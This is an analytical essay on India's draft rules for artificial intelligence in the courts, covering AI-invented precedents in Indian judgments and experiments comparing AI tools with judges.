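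The rule on credibility is also awkwardly drafted. The draft defines risk scoring in terms of future behaviour, but a witness's credibility is mostly about whether they are telling the truth about the past. Regulation 20 names credibility expressly, so a court would very likely apply the ban anyway. A tool that highlights contradictions between a witness's police statement and later testimony is harder to classify. It gives no score, and a court could call it document summarisation, yet the judge's opinion of the witness might depend on which contradictions the tool picked out. Sharma, in *AI-assisted filings need a court-ready provenance record*, observes that dividing uses into permitted and prohibited ones misses those that fall in between, as this tool would.

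### Would the rules ban the language models they allow?

The draft defines a "black box" as an AI system, typically one using deep learning, whose logic cannot be explained by rules or factors that the user or the affected person can identify. Large language models seem to fit this definition because they are deep neural networks with billions of numerical settings, and a judge cannot tell from those settings why a model selected one precedent over another.

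The draft's definition of a large language model mentions its ability to translate, summarise and do legal research, and regulation 19 permits all three uses. Takshashila points out that no other technology can translate or summarise fluently on a large scale.

Regulation 20 prohibits opaque or unexplainable AI in any court process that may materially affect a party's rights or liberty. Legal research counts as a court process, and research for a bail hearing may affect someone's liberty, so taken literally, the prohibition would cover the research assistants that regulation 19 allows. Regulation 7 is milder, requiring only "heightened scrutiny" of opaque systems and restrictions on their use where the risk is high. LiveLaw reports that SCAORA calls this a contradiction and would ban opaque systems from high-risk work. SCAORA also asks how an officer can realistically answer for a system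 whose reasoning nobody can follow.

The best reply is in the definition of explainability. A system counts as explainable if it can explain, on request and in terms a non-technical person can understand, how it reached its output. A language model can easily generate a clear explanation of why it chose a precedent, but that explanation may have little to do with how it actually made the choice. If courts accept such explanations, almost every language model will pass and the prohibition will have little effect. Hardly any will pass if courts insist on a true account, and the permission to use AI for research will then be of little use in the cases that matter most.

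The committee could avoid this by asking whether the judge can check the output without relying on the system. A judge can open a cited precedent and read it, but has no similar way to check a flight-risk score. The draft doesn't include this test, though it would fit the rest of the text quite well.

### Who would approve and check the tools?

The apex body would set minimum standards for all courts. The Supreme Court of India's draft describes it as permanent and full-time, with at least twelve members, five committees and a research centre. Six members would be serving judges, who already have full-time jobs, so the experts and staff would probably do much of the work.

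The Supreme Court and every High Court would also have an AI committee of at least three judges, which would meet at least once every three months. Each committee would have its own secretariat, headed by an officer of district judge rank. The secretariat would record AI incidents and develop training. It would also have to review tools already in use within a year of the rules taking effect. In a state that adopted the rules, this review would include Adalat AI's transcription software.

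SCAORA finds the structure too bureaucratic and wants its president to have a seat on the apex body. The draft already reserves at least one seat for an advocate, but the Chief Justice of India would choose the advocate.

Mishra and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which is that the apex body would have to both regulate and promote AI, and some of its committees would build the tools it approves. The draft offers some protection by giving the final decision to the apex body rather than the committee that built the tool. But the body would still be judging its own committees' work, and no outsider would review its decisions.

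The rules on audits have the same problem. Every AI system must undergo a technical, legal and ethical audit at least once a year. Regulation 38 requires the audits to be "in-house" and forbids giving source code, algorithms or data to a third party for an audit outside the court's premises. Takshashila argues that this confuses confidentiality with independence, and that outside auditors with security clearance could provide both. The wording may still allow an outside expert to examine a system inside the court building, and if the committee meant to allow that, it should say so.

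An in-house audit might also have little to examine, because many AI systems run on a company's own computers and the company can change the model at any time. SFLC.in's *Comments on the draft ‘Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence’* (2026) criticises the draft for lacking specific provisions for reviewing updates. National Law University, Jodhpur would cancel a system's approval after any material change until the system was reassessed. The draft relies on a general duty of "continuous monitoring" and a power to order more frequent audits. The university also wants rules for AI agents, which take actions such as filing or scheduling on their own, and would require human approval before an agent changed a court record. The draft mentions agents once and does not define them.

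The draft requires a human reviewer but doesn't require anyone to find out whether the reviewer actually checks the output. Takshashila has the most practical suggestion on human review. Systems would record how often officers accept or override their output, and auditors would examine the figures. An officer who never overrode a tool in a year may have had no errors to correct, but is more likely to have stopped checking.

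Each court must keep a register of its AI systems, with their approved purposes, suppliers, audits and incidents. Supreme Court Observer writes that the draft does not state whether the public could see it. Regulation 37 does refer to publication on the court's website, but subject to data protection, confidentiality and cyber security, so a court could easily find a reason to keep the register private.

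### Who must disclose the use of AI?

Under regulation 43, a court must inform the parties when an AI tool materially assists in managing the case, analysing documents or administering the court in a way that may affect the proceedings. This applies to all the uses in regulation 19. The court must also declare its use of AI on a form in Annexure II, and parties and lawyers must declare theirs on a form in Annexure I. The committee published neither form with the draft, so it is unclear whether an accused person would learn only that the judge had used AI, or also what the AI had produced. Mishra and colleagues would have the court disclose the nature of the output and whether the judge followed it.

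SCAORA wants to drop the declaration for lawyers. It argues that lawyers are already personally responsible for everything they file, and that admitting to using AI could prejudice a client or influence the judge. According to Bar and Bench, it proposes instead that lawyers certify that they have personally verified every citation.

This would deal with invented precedents more directly than a declaration would, because a lawyer can truthfully declare the use of AI without having read the cases. But the committee could sensibly require both. A declaration also covers evidence and applies to litigants without lawyers, who have no professional duties. It also shows the court when to ask what checks somebody has made.

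The declaration also needs a limit. Supreme Court Observer asks whether it would cover translation software or the grammar suggestions in a word processor. If it did, nearly every document would carry a declaration, and judges would soon stop noticing them.

The draft places a much heavier duty in its definition of generative AI. Nobody may file AI-generated content until it has gone through a "designated centralised mechanism" for verification. Regulation 44 would create an authority to set the verification standards. The draft sets no deadline for the check and makes no exception for urgent cases.

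### One bail application

Suppose a High Court has brought all the rules into force. A man accused of burglary applies to it for bail after a trial court refused him bail. The police papers are in Kannada, but the High Court works in English.

| Step | What AI may do | Who must check it | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Help the lawyer write the application, and flag defects for the registry | The lawyer checks the application; a nominated officer checks the defects, unless the secretariat has certified the tool | The lawyer tells the court; the court tells the parties if the tool may affect the proceedings |
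| Listing | Schedule the hearing and rank its urgency, without predicting the man's conduct | A nominated officer, unless the secretariat has certified the tool | The parties, on the same condition |
| Translation | Translate the police papers into English | A person who can compare the translation with the original | The parties, on the same condition |
| Research | Find precedents and summarise them and the case file | The officer responsible for the tool, who may waive the check for written reasons | The parties, on the same condition |
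| Order | Draft text, with specific approval, but not assess flight risk, reoffending or bail eligibility | The judge, who must decide independently | The court declares its use on the Annexure II form |

If the man's lawyer used a language model, the application might have to wait at the first step for central verification while the man sat in jail. A careful lawyer might write it without AI to avoid the delay, and a careless one might use AI and not mention it.

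Ranking a bail application low on the list could keep the applicant in jail for another week. SCAORA argues more generally that listing and checking for defects can influence the outcome of a case, and would restrict AI in administrative work that can do so. Two of the draft regulations conflict on this. Regulation 8 would let a certified listing tool run without prior checks because listing is an administrative function, while regulation 12 requires a human in the loop for uses of AI that carry a higher risk to personal liberty. Ranking bail applications surely carries that risk, so regulation 12 ought to prevail, but a busy registry would have reason to prefer regulation 8 because it requires less checking.

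The tool could rank him by how long he had been in custody, which is a fact, but it could not move him down the list on the grounds that people with similar records tend to abscond.

Somebody would have to compare the translation with the Kannada original. Takshashila would match the amount of checking to the risk, because it thinks checking every line of a routine notice would cost too much. A police statement in a bail case would still need a full check.

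During research, the judge could ask for bail decisions in burglary cases and read them. Asking whether this man should get bail would break regulation 20. It is less clear whether the judge could ask how often courts grant bail in such cases, because the answer would be a statistic about past cases that the judge could easily use as a prediction.

The judge would then decide and write the order, or edit an AI draft if the court had approved a tool for drafting. A judge who pasted the file into a public chatbot and asked for a draft would break several rules. The chatbot would not be approved, and the file would contain sensitive data that may not leave the court's systems without written authorisation. Sharing the judge's own thinking with the chatbot might also compromise the confidentiality of deliberations, which regulation 20 protects.

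### What could a harmed party do?

Regulation 52 lets a party harmed by a prohibited use of AI apply to the court where it happened. After a hearing, that court may make whatever order it thinks fit. If the judge had used a score for flight risk, the man could apply under this regulation.

He could not use the remedy if the listing tool had delayed his hearing, or if a wrong translation had attributed to a witness something they hadn't said. The remedy covers only prohibited uses, and listing and translation are permitted. He would have to rely on the ordinary law, which regulation 53 preserves, for instance by asking the Supreme Court to overturn the refusal of bail. High Courts may create wider complaint procedures, but they don't have to.

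National Law University, Jodhpur proposes extending the remedy to harm from any breach of the rules and sending complaints about a court's own use of AI to a higher court. Under the present draft, the man might have to ask the judge who used the score to rule that using it was wrong. He would first have to know that the judge had used it, which would depend largely on the unpublished form in Annexure II.

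The draft is also vague about the consequences for people who break the rules. Under regulation 21, every breach of a prohibition must be reported to the AI secretariat and then to the AI committee, which can suspend the system or order other remedies. Mishra and colleagues note that the regulation does not name who must report a breach and provides for no action against the individual responsible. The committee's power to order "such remedial measures" as it thinks appropriate might include disciplining that person, but a judge or clerk could not tell from the draft what penalty to expect.

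### When would the rules start?

The AI Committee extended the deadline for comments to 15 July. LiveLaw reported that Justice Narasimha assured SCAORA that the committee would discuss the draft and the association's recommendations at length in the following weeks. Jagran still described the rules as a draft on 24 November, and no final version had appeared by early December.

Once the rules were final, each High Court would set its own date for them to take effect, and could set different dates for different provisions. A High Court could, for example, bring the permissions in regulation 19 into force a year before the prohibitions in regulation 20, though that would be hard to defend. National Law University, Jodhpur, wants every High Court to adopt the rules within 24 months of the Supreme Court doing so.

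The Supreme Court's power to impose such a deadline is doubtful. SCAORA and Mishra and colleagues point out that the draft does not name the legal power it relies on. The Supreme Court's rule-making power, in Article 145 of the Constitution, covers only its own practice, and the High Courts have separate powers. The separate starting dates partly answer this objection, because no High Court would come under the rules until its own chief justice agreed. But a High Court that agreed would also have to follow the apex body's "minimum mandatory standards", including any issued after it agreed.

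Mishra and colleagues propose binding rules for the Supreme Court and a model version that each High Court could adopt under its own powers. The Supreme Court's e-Committee, which oversees the computerisation of the courts, has already issued such model rules for live-streaming hearings. The proposal would give the rules a firmer legal basis but would not make them uniform.

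## Can AI change the outcome of a case that a judge still decides?

A judge who makes the final decision can still reach a different result because of what an AI tool found, left out or wrote. The Chief Justice was right in August that the courts' AI tools do not determine outcomes, if determining an outcome means having the last word. Indian judges sign their own orders, with or without the new rules.

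One way to test whether AI influenced a decision is to ask whether the same judge would have decided the case differently without it. Judges cannot easily run this test on themselves. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on interviews with American judges who adopted the technology early, all of whom agreed that judges must remain "the deciders". A judge can sincerely hold that view about who should have the final say and still not notice that an AI summary omitted something.

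Two of the Chief Justice's colleagues have sounded more worried than he did. Eight weeks before his August remarks, Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe wrote in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026) that AI was more than an aid, calling it "an alternative to our own thinking, reasoning and even decision making". Justice Narasimha chairs the committee that wrote the draft rules.

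Other people have always influenced judges. Lawyers choose which precedents to cite, clerks summarise files and stenographers mishear witnesses, yet people still regard the judge as deciding the case. AI differs mainly in scale. Careless clerks make different mistakes in different courtrooms, but if thousands of courts use the same tool, they may all miss the same precedent. Judges also learn over the years which clerks to double-check, which is harder to do with a tool whose errors can change overnight after a software update.

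### Where can the influence enter?

Suppose a tenant is fighting an eviction, and an old High Court decision would protect her. The judge's AI research tool misses it but finds five other decisions, all real. The judge reads them, applies them correctly and evicts her. In *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari of the Andhra Pradesh High Court warned that AI tools may lack access to the full body of law or overlook important authorities. The tenant's lawyer might cite the missing decision, but a tenant with a bad lawyer, or none, depends on the judge to find it.

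A summary can do similar harm. Suppose the file contains a receipt showing that the landlord accepted rent after telling her to leave, and the summary omits it. A judge who checks every sentence of the summary against the file will find no mistake, because that check covers only what the summary includes.

Highlighting may be safer than summarizing, because the reader still has the rest of the page in view. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 206 law students assessed legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighted passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

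A mistranslated statement could make a witness appear to admit something she denied. A judge who doesn't read her language would have no reason to suspect the error, especially if the English version was fluent. No reported Indian case seems to have depended on a machine translation yet, though such a case may have gone unnoticed.

A ready-made draft works differently, because the judge can see all of it. The danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI to lawyers, cites research by Cornell and Vanderbilt universities in which anchoring and the framing of a question influenced 167 American magistrate judges. The research was about human judgment in general, so it doesn't measure how strongly an AI draft would influence a judge. A draft order evicting the tenant also makes eviction much less work than letting the tenant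 stay, because the judge can accept the draft with a signature but has to write new reasons to reject it.

Kerala's High Court has avoided this problem by banning the use of generative AI to draft judgments, according to an article by the law firm S.S. Rana & Co. on the Chambers and Partners website.

These errors would all be hard to prove from a finished judgment. Nearly all the known Indian cases involve invented precedents, which anyone can detect by looking up the citation. The same article cites a February 2026 report by the research groups DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab, which found that courts had adopted AI in a largely ad hoc way and documented it poorly. Omissions therefore probably make up a larger share of the problem than they do of the known cases.

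### The judge in Vijayawada

In August 2025, a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh, used an AI tool while handling a property dispute that had begun in 2019. She later said it was the first time she had used one. The court had appointed an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a site and reports back, to establish whether the disputed land fell within a plot that one defendant had bought. The defendants wanted the report struck out, alleging that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and had not taken a surveyor, despite the High Court's direction to do so.

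The judge refused, holding that the report was one piece of evidence among others and that the defendants could challenge it at the trial. She cited four precedents, but none of them existed, and the reference for one gave the year as 1071.

The defendants' lawyer could not find the four cases by name or by reference and told the High Court, which asked the trial judge to explain. She reported that the tool had displayed the citations, that she had believed them genuine, and that she had since searched the law journals and official databases without finding them. The invented text therefore came from the judge, but Shrivastava (2026), in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, a LiveLaw report, mistakenly attributes it to a litigant.

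Tilhari thought the invented citations had not changed the result. He held that a higher court should step in only if such citations led the judge to rely on a wrong legal principle or apply the law wrongly. Genuine Supreme Court decisions supported what the trial judge had done, so Tilhari dismissed the defendants' petition in January 2026.

He was probably right about this order, which left the real dispute for the trial. But his test compares an order with the law, so it cannot show what the judge would have done without the tool. On many questions, such as whether to grant bail or how long a sentence to impose, the law allows more than one answer. An invented precedent could move a judge from one lawful answer to another, and the order would still pass the test.

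The Supreme Court took a harder line. In an interim order of 27 February in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), Justices Narasimha and Aradhe declared that a decision based on fake judgments was "not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, and that legal consequences would follow. They also stopped the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report while the case was pending. The invented precedents thus did affect the litigation, but in favour of the defendants, who gained, at least for the time being, much of what the trial judge had refused them.

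On 5 May, the two judges asked the Bar Council of India to form a committee of experts. Yadav's *Supreme Court and AI* reports that they made the request orally and passed no order. According to Shrivastava, they also asked who is responsible when a judge's own research produces a fake case. The Bar Council was an odd body to ask, because it regulates lawyers, while trial judges answer to their High Court.

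### The company tribunal

The National Company Law Tribunal decides whether insolvency proceedings against a company should begin. In August 2024, its Mumbai bench admitted the Jammu and Kashmir Bank's application against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's loans. A suspended director of Essel appealed. She argued that a corporate reorganisation had moved the liability to another company and that the bank had given up the guarantee. The appeal tribunal dismissed her appeal in September 2025, after listing six precedents that the first tribunal had relied on.

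In the Supreme Court, the director's lawyer, Madhavi Divan, pointed out that these authorities were false. Supreme Court Observer counts them as six hallucinated judgments, but the judges checked them and found that three of the cases did not exist. Two others were real cases with correct references, but they did not contain the paragraphs that the tribunal quoted. The sixth had a real reference that belonged to a case with a different name, and the quoted paragraph was also invented.

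A clerk who searched a database for all six references would have caught four at most. To catch the other two, the clerk would have had to open the judgment and look for the quoted words. A rule that only requires confirming that a case exists would therefore miss a good part of the problem.

The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited the cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The bank had an obvious interest in saying so, but the judgment records no other explanation.

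It is unclear whether the false precedents affected the result. The Supreme Court of India held that a decision relying on such material is no decision at all, "irrespective of whether such material had a direct or indirect bearing". It set aside the orders of both tribunals, left the merits open and asked the first tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks. The bank may well win again, because the appeal tribunal had also relied on a clause that kept the guarantee in force after any merger of the guarantor, and that argument does not depend on precedent. Even so, the application returned to the first tribunal 22 months after the original order.

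Unlike the Chief Justice's speeches, this judgment binds the courts below, and it replaces the Andhra Pradesh approach with a much stricter one. Courts no longer have to reconstruct what persuaded a judge, which is usually impossible. But a party who did nothing wrong can lose a sound order because of one fake citation on a minor point, and a losing party with money has a new reason to search every judgment for fake citations. In a bail case, the strict rule could even undo a prisoner's release. An exception for orders that plainly stand without the fake material would have been fairer, though courts would sometimes have to guess what persuaded the judge.

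The judges also limited the rule to one kind of AI error, fake material used as if it were precedent, and said that it did not affect the rightful use of AI. If the tribunal's software had overlooked a genuine decision in the director's favour, she would have had to win an ordinary appeal.

The Supreme Court of India turned its earlier oral request into a direction that the Bar Council form a committee and set disciplinary consequences for lawyers. It called judges' reliance on invented cases a "serious lapse" but prescribed no procedure for it.

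### The judge who asked ChatGPT about bail

The best-known and most open use of AI by an Indian judge came in March 2023, when Justice Anoop Chitkara (2023) of the Punjab and Haryana High Court refused bail to a man accused of taking part in a fatal attack. His order in *Jaswinder Singh @ Jassi v. State of Punjab and another* includes a question he put to ChatGPT and the complete answer.

The order suggests that the judge consulted ChatGPT after the bail hearing, although DW, the German broadcaster, describes him as stopping the hearing to type the question. The hearing ended on 21 February, when he reserved his decision, and he gave it on 27 March. Under the heading "Reasoning", he relied on the man's alleged role, a weapon the police had recovered, two earlier cases of attempted murder and the cruelty of the attack, and concluded that there was no case for bail. ChatGPT appears after that,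 under "Post-reasoning".

Justice Chitkara asked what the law on bail was when attackers had acted with cruelty. The answer was that a judge might be less inclined to grant bail in such cases, or might set a very high amount, but that the presumption of innocence still applied and bail remained possible. It was general and cited no statute or case. He added that his reference to it was not an opinion on the merits and was meant only to give a broader picture of the law.

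Going by the written ruling, the AI text had no effect on the result. Nobody else can be completely sure, because judges don't always write their reasons in the order they thought of them. But the judge's question to the AI already assumed that cruelty mattered, which suggests he had reached that view on his own. He published both the question and the answer, so the accused could have challenged them on appeal. The judge in Vijayawada, by contrast, disclosed nothing until the High Court asked her.

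If the chatbot's answer had no influence, there was no clear reason to include it in the order. A reader who sees a bail refusal followed by a chatbot's agreement may reasonably wonder whether the agreement affected the decision. The judge could have avoided that doubt by leaving the answer out, but then nobody would have known he had asked the chatbot.

### Who finds the mistakes?

In Vijayawada and in the company tribunal's case, a lawyer for the losing side discovered the invented authorities after the decision. The appeal tribunal had repeated all six without noticing, and it seems to have trusted the tribunal below. The Supreme Court remarked that courts implicitly trust lawyers on precedents, but that does not explain this failure very well, because by the bank's account no lawyer had cited the six.

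Mistakes in a lawyer's filing are more likely to be caught before the court rules than mistakes in a judge's private research, because the opposing side has a reason and a chance to check the filing. In another insolvency dispute, reported by LatestLaws, one side alleged that a filing by the promoter Deepak Raheja relied on more than 100 judgments that did not exist. The parties don't see a judge's private research until it appears in the order.

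Judges could largely fix this by telling the parties which precedents they have found and inviting comments before deciding. This would take some time, though much less than the 22 months lost in the tribunal. It would also help with omissions, because a lawyer who sees that the judge has missed the leading case will mention it.

On 26 March 2026, the same two Supreme Court judges called invented judgments a problem of epidemic proportions, according to the blog Law and Other Things.

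### Do judges trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. People may act on a wrong answer, as the Vijayawada judge did, or overlook something because the machine did not flag it. Its strength depends partly on workload and on how a person thinks, so it is a concern in Indian trial courts, where caseloads are heavy.

Until recently, nearly all experiments with real judges were about risk scores, which India's draft rules would ban. Most of these scores come from simple formulas that add up points for things like age and criminal record. The technology is older, but these experiments provide the only randomised field evidence on how advice from a formula changes judges' decisions in individual cases.

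*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first hearings after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin. The formula calculated a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen half. The judge chose between cash bail, which requires the arrested person to deposit money, and release on a signed promise to return.

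The decisions of judges who saw the recommendation matched it in 75.5% of cases, compared with 69.9% for judges who did not see it.

| Recommendation | Cash bail imposed, recommendation hidden | Cash bail imposed, recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Release on a promise | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

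The formula changed who got cash bail but hardly changed the share of people who got it, so an official looking only at totals would miss the effect. Taken at face value, the rise in agreement means that seeing the recommendation changed at least one decision in eighteen, although the margin of error is wide.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges who saw the recommendation were no better at predicting who would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. The formula still influenced outcomes, even though the judge made every decision. An assurance that the tool leaves the decision to the judge would have been true, but it would not have ruled out that influence.

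Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this and other research and are more relaxed. They conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges and that there is no sign of over-reliance. In one laboratory study, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. A review of 22 observational studies did find somewhat less imprisonment where courts used scores, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. In another study, the influence of the recommendations shrank over time. (They also give 70% as the rate at which Dane County judges followed a score they had seen. That is the rate for judges who had not seen it.)

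The review's conclusion is reasonable for risk scores, but it does not carry over easily to the tools in Indian courts, and the review excludes research and drafting tools. A judge can easily disagree with a score, because it is a separate opinion about a person the judge can also assess. But a judge learns about the case partly through a summary or a list of precedents, and to override either, the judge would have to know what it had left out.

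### What have trials with language models found?

Experiments with judges using language models are only beginning. In the largest, Mehmood and colleagues gave Pakistani trial judges an AI assistant. They counted finished cases and collected about 4,000 judgments that participants wrote before and after its introduction. Judges with the assistant produced more text that a detection program classified as AI-generated. Writing quality did not fall and may have risen slightly, and the researchers found little sign of new gender or religious bias in the language.

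The quality of a judgment is difficult to measure, and lawyers often disagree about it. The researchers had a GPT model compare pairs of judgments by the same judge, then asked two experienced Pakistani lawyers to do the same without knowing which was which. The lawyers' pooled view matched the model's choice in 70.6% of pairs, almost as often as the two lawyers agreed with each other (73%).

None of these measures shows whether AI changed who won. The slight fall in appeals is encouraging. Decisions may have improved, but losing parties may also have found better-written orders harder to attack. Comparing how often each group of judges convicted or granted bail would be a better test, but it would need reliable results for each judge instead of district totals.

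Training can reduce the risk. In the chat logs, judges with specific training asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more effort to verify, and used the assistant more for improving text and summarising. Asking for clearer prose in a written decision is safer because the judge has already decided the case. Summaries are riskier, for the reasons above.

The closest thing to a direct test of human review comes from Los Angeles. When a company sues over a debt and the defendant never responds, the court may grant a default judgment, but staff should first check that the papers meet the legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that checks seven of these requirements. For each, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passage in the file it relies on.

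Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes, and some were randomly given the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Average accuracy on the seven requirements rose from about 88% to about 94%, and the work went 26% faster. The gains were largest where a reviewer had to search many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. Accuracy barely changed when the task was to compare one document with another.

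The students caught most, but not all, of the assistant's mistakes. For several requirements, they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students without the assistant had judged correctly. There were few such errors, and the benefit of correct recommendations outweighed them. Eleven cases had defects so serious that the court should have refused judgment. Students without the assistant rejected eight of them and those with it rejected nine, a difference too small to prove much.

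Human review without AI was also flawed. Among 92 randomly chosen requests, the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented judgment, and the court had granted all six. The people in those cases did not get the full, attentive reading by a judge that critics often compare judicial AI with.

### When does human review work?

The Los Angeles students had good conditions. Court staff there spend about four minutes on a case. Judging by their average time per requirement, the students with the assistant needed a little over four minutes, and those without it nearly six. A court that adopted the assistant and expected staff to work faster than they do now would be asking them to check less than the students did. Indian trial judges with long daily lists have about as little time per case.

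Access to the source matters as much as time. The assistant placed each quotation next to its recommendation, and a click opened the original page. Software confirmed that the words appeared in the file before the assistant could use them. An Indian research tool could do the same with precedents. Such a tool would have stopped all six false authorities in the company tribunal's case, including the invented paragraphs. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's wrong answers, while evidence they could check tended to reduce this.

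Even so, quotations don't show what a tool failed to find. One requirement in the study was that the papers show every sale of the debt from one company to the next. Six cases failed this requirement, and students caught three of the six whether or not they had the assistant. Noticing that a sale is missing is rather like noticing that a precedent is missing, though six cases are far too few for a firm conclusion.

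Judges can also protect themselves by forming a view before using AI. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, the American judge Schlegel advises colleagues to review the record, hear the arguments and struggle with the hard questions first. Otherwise, he warns, the tool may start to shape the analysis and strengthen a bias the judge already has, without the judge noticing. He suggests starting to use AI on issues where the judge already knows the answer, which is also an easy way to learn how often a tool is wrong.

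This is good advice for research and drafting. It is harder to follow with summaries, because a judge has to read the file to form an independent view of the facts, and then the summary saves no time. A sensible compromise would be for the judge to read the key documents in full, such as the main witness statements, and use AI to find passages in the rest.

A judge could also write down a provisional decision in one line before opening the tool. Comparing these notes with the final orders would show how often AI changed a judge's mind, which no Indian court knows. Takshashila's proposed log of accepted and overridden outputs would be less informative, because a judge who accepts a recommendation may have agreed with it anyway. Comparing the notes with the orders would still not show whether the changes were for the better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 American judges in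 which some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they made good use of details it lacked. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

### Who gets heard first?

The order in which a court hears cases is much harder to review, and it can affect the outcome. A family who asks a court to stop the demolition of their house has in practice lost the case if the hearing comes the day after the demolition. Which judge hears them may matter too, since judges differ. Supreme Court Observer writes that administrative assistance does not determine the outcome of litigation, which is often true, but not when a hearing comes too late.

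The Chief Justice's power to assign cases in the Supreme Court comes from the Court's rules and convention, and the Constitution does not expressly grant it. The Court accepted this in *Shanti Bhushan v. Union of India* in 2018. Eklavya Dwivedi, the advocate-on-record who hopes that AI will make the allocation more transparent, calls the present arrangement a "unilateral and unchecked power". He argues that software would at least apply the same scrutiny to every case.

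Uniform treatment is an advantage over one person's discretion, but it makes the process transparent only if the Court publishes the criteria and records each departure from them. If a language model ranked petitions by urgency for reasons nobody could state, the discretion would move from the Chief Justice to the model's supplier. The Court may not need AI to decide which judge hears a case. A computer could draw a judge at random from those who handle that type of case, and anyone could understand the rule.

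Judging urgency does require a person or a program to read the petition, so Dwivedi's worry about one-sided pleadings applies here too. He suggests that courts order parties to pay costs for inaccurate pleadings, to deter them from manipulating the software. He nevertheless answered "None that I foresee" when asked about the greatest danger of using AI in listing.

That seems too optimistic. Exaggerated petitions can fool registry staff too, but a lawyer cannot test drafts on them first. If the listing tool were built on a commercial model, a lawyer could try twenty versions of the opening paragraph on a similar model and file the one it ranked most urgent. Wealthy clients would learn to do this first. A costs order would come only after the hearing, if anyone noticed, and would not help the litigant whose case had been pushed down the list.

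That litigant would also struggle to find out what had happened. A lawyer can look up a precedent and discover that it was invented, but a party whose case comes up on the 19th cannot know that it should have come up on the 12th. The judge cannot correct the mistake either, because the case did not reach the courtroom on the 12th.

Some Indian courts may already be moving in this direction. The Chambers and Partners article describes Gujarat's High Court as deploying "predictive docket management", but doesn't explain what the software predicts. Nobody appears to have published a trial of AI listing in India. A court could run one quite cheaply by letting the software rank cases for a few months while the registry kept listing them as before. Judges could then examine the cases that the software ranked much lower than the staff did, before its rankings delayed anyone's hearing.

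## How do AI systems compare with judges on the same case?

In the trials with Pakistani judges and Los Angeles law students, a person decided each case with help from software. Other researchers have had an AI system decide alone. They give it the same papers that judges were given in an earlier experiment, then compare the rulings. If the AI and the judges always agreed, whatever the Chief Justice means by conscience would have to be found somewhere other than in the result.

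The two best-known experiments used American federal judges. Nobody seems to have given Indian judges and an AI system the same case file, so the evidence from India comes from law exams, software that predicts judgments, and court records.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, a simulated war-crimes appeal. It was based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Two other legal scholars, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, had earlier given the same appeal to 31 US federal judges.

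The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. The defendant's character was irrelevant to the legal question, so a judge who only applied the law would have responded to the precedent and ignored the character.

GPT-4o followed the precedent, and the sympathetic portrait made no difference to its decisions. The portrait influenced the federal judges much more than the precedent did. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

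The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge (Posner and Saran, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

Posner and Saran had another model, Claude, draft that summary and edited it lightly. The draft suggested that AI could be valuable in cases where emotion might cloud a judge's judgment, and they added that they doubted there were many such cases. They left in the draft's claim that formalism is embedded in the tested model's architecture, which the experiment cannot show.

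Only about eight of the 31 judges decided each of the four versions. The case was a single appeal in an unusual field of law, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. The experiment shows one way a model and judges can differ, but it is a poor guide to how AI would decide cases today.

### A road accident between two states

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an invented but ordinary car accident case. The case involved two American states, Kansas and Nebraska. The accident happened in one, and both parties lived in the other. Only one state capped the damages an injured person could claim, so the award depended on which state's law applied.

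The researchers assigned some judges to a hypothetical court in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. They assigned the others to one in South Dakota, which has a looser standard: the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. In a case like this, that would usually be the state where both parties live. The researchers also swapped Kansas and Nebraska, and made either the injured person or the defendant more sympathetic.

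If the judges had followed the law, their results would have reversed when the states were swapped. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law made a difference. In an earlier version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. They also reported fairly good evidence that a firm rule constrains judges more than a loose standard, but by 2022 they called this evidence weak too.

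Posner and Saran gave the accident case to language models in a later study, *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, followed the law in 100% of their decisions under both the rule and the standard, though some other models did less well. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, contrasts the models' results with those of the human judges, who reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally made factual or legal errors.

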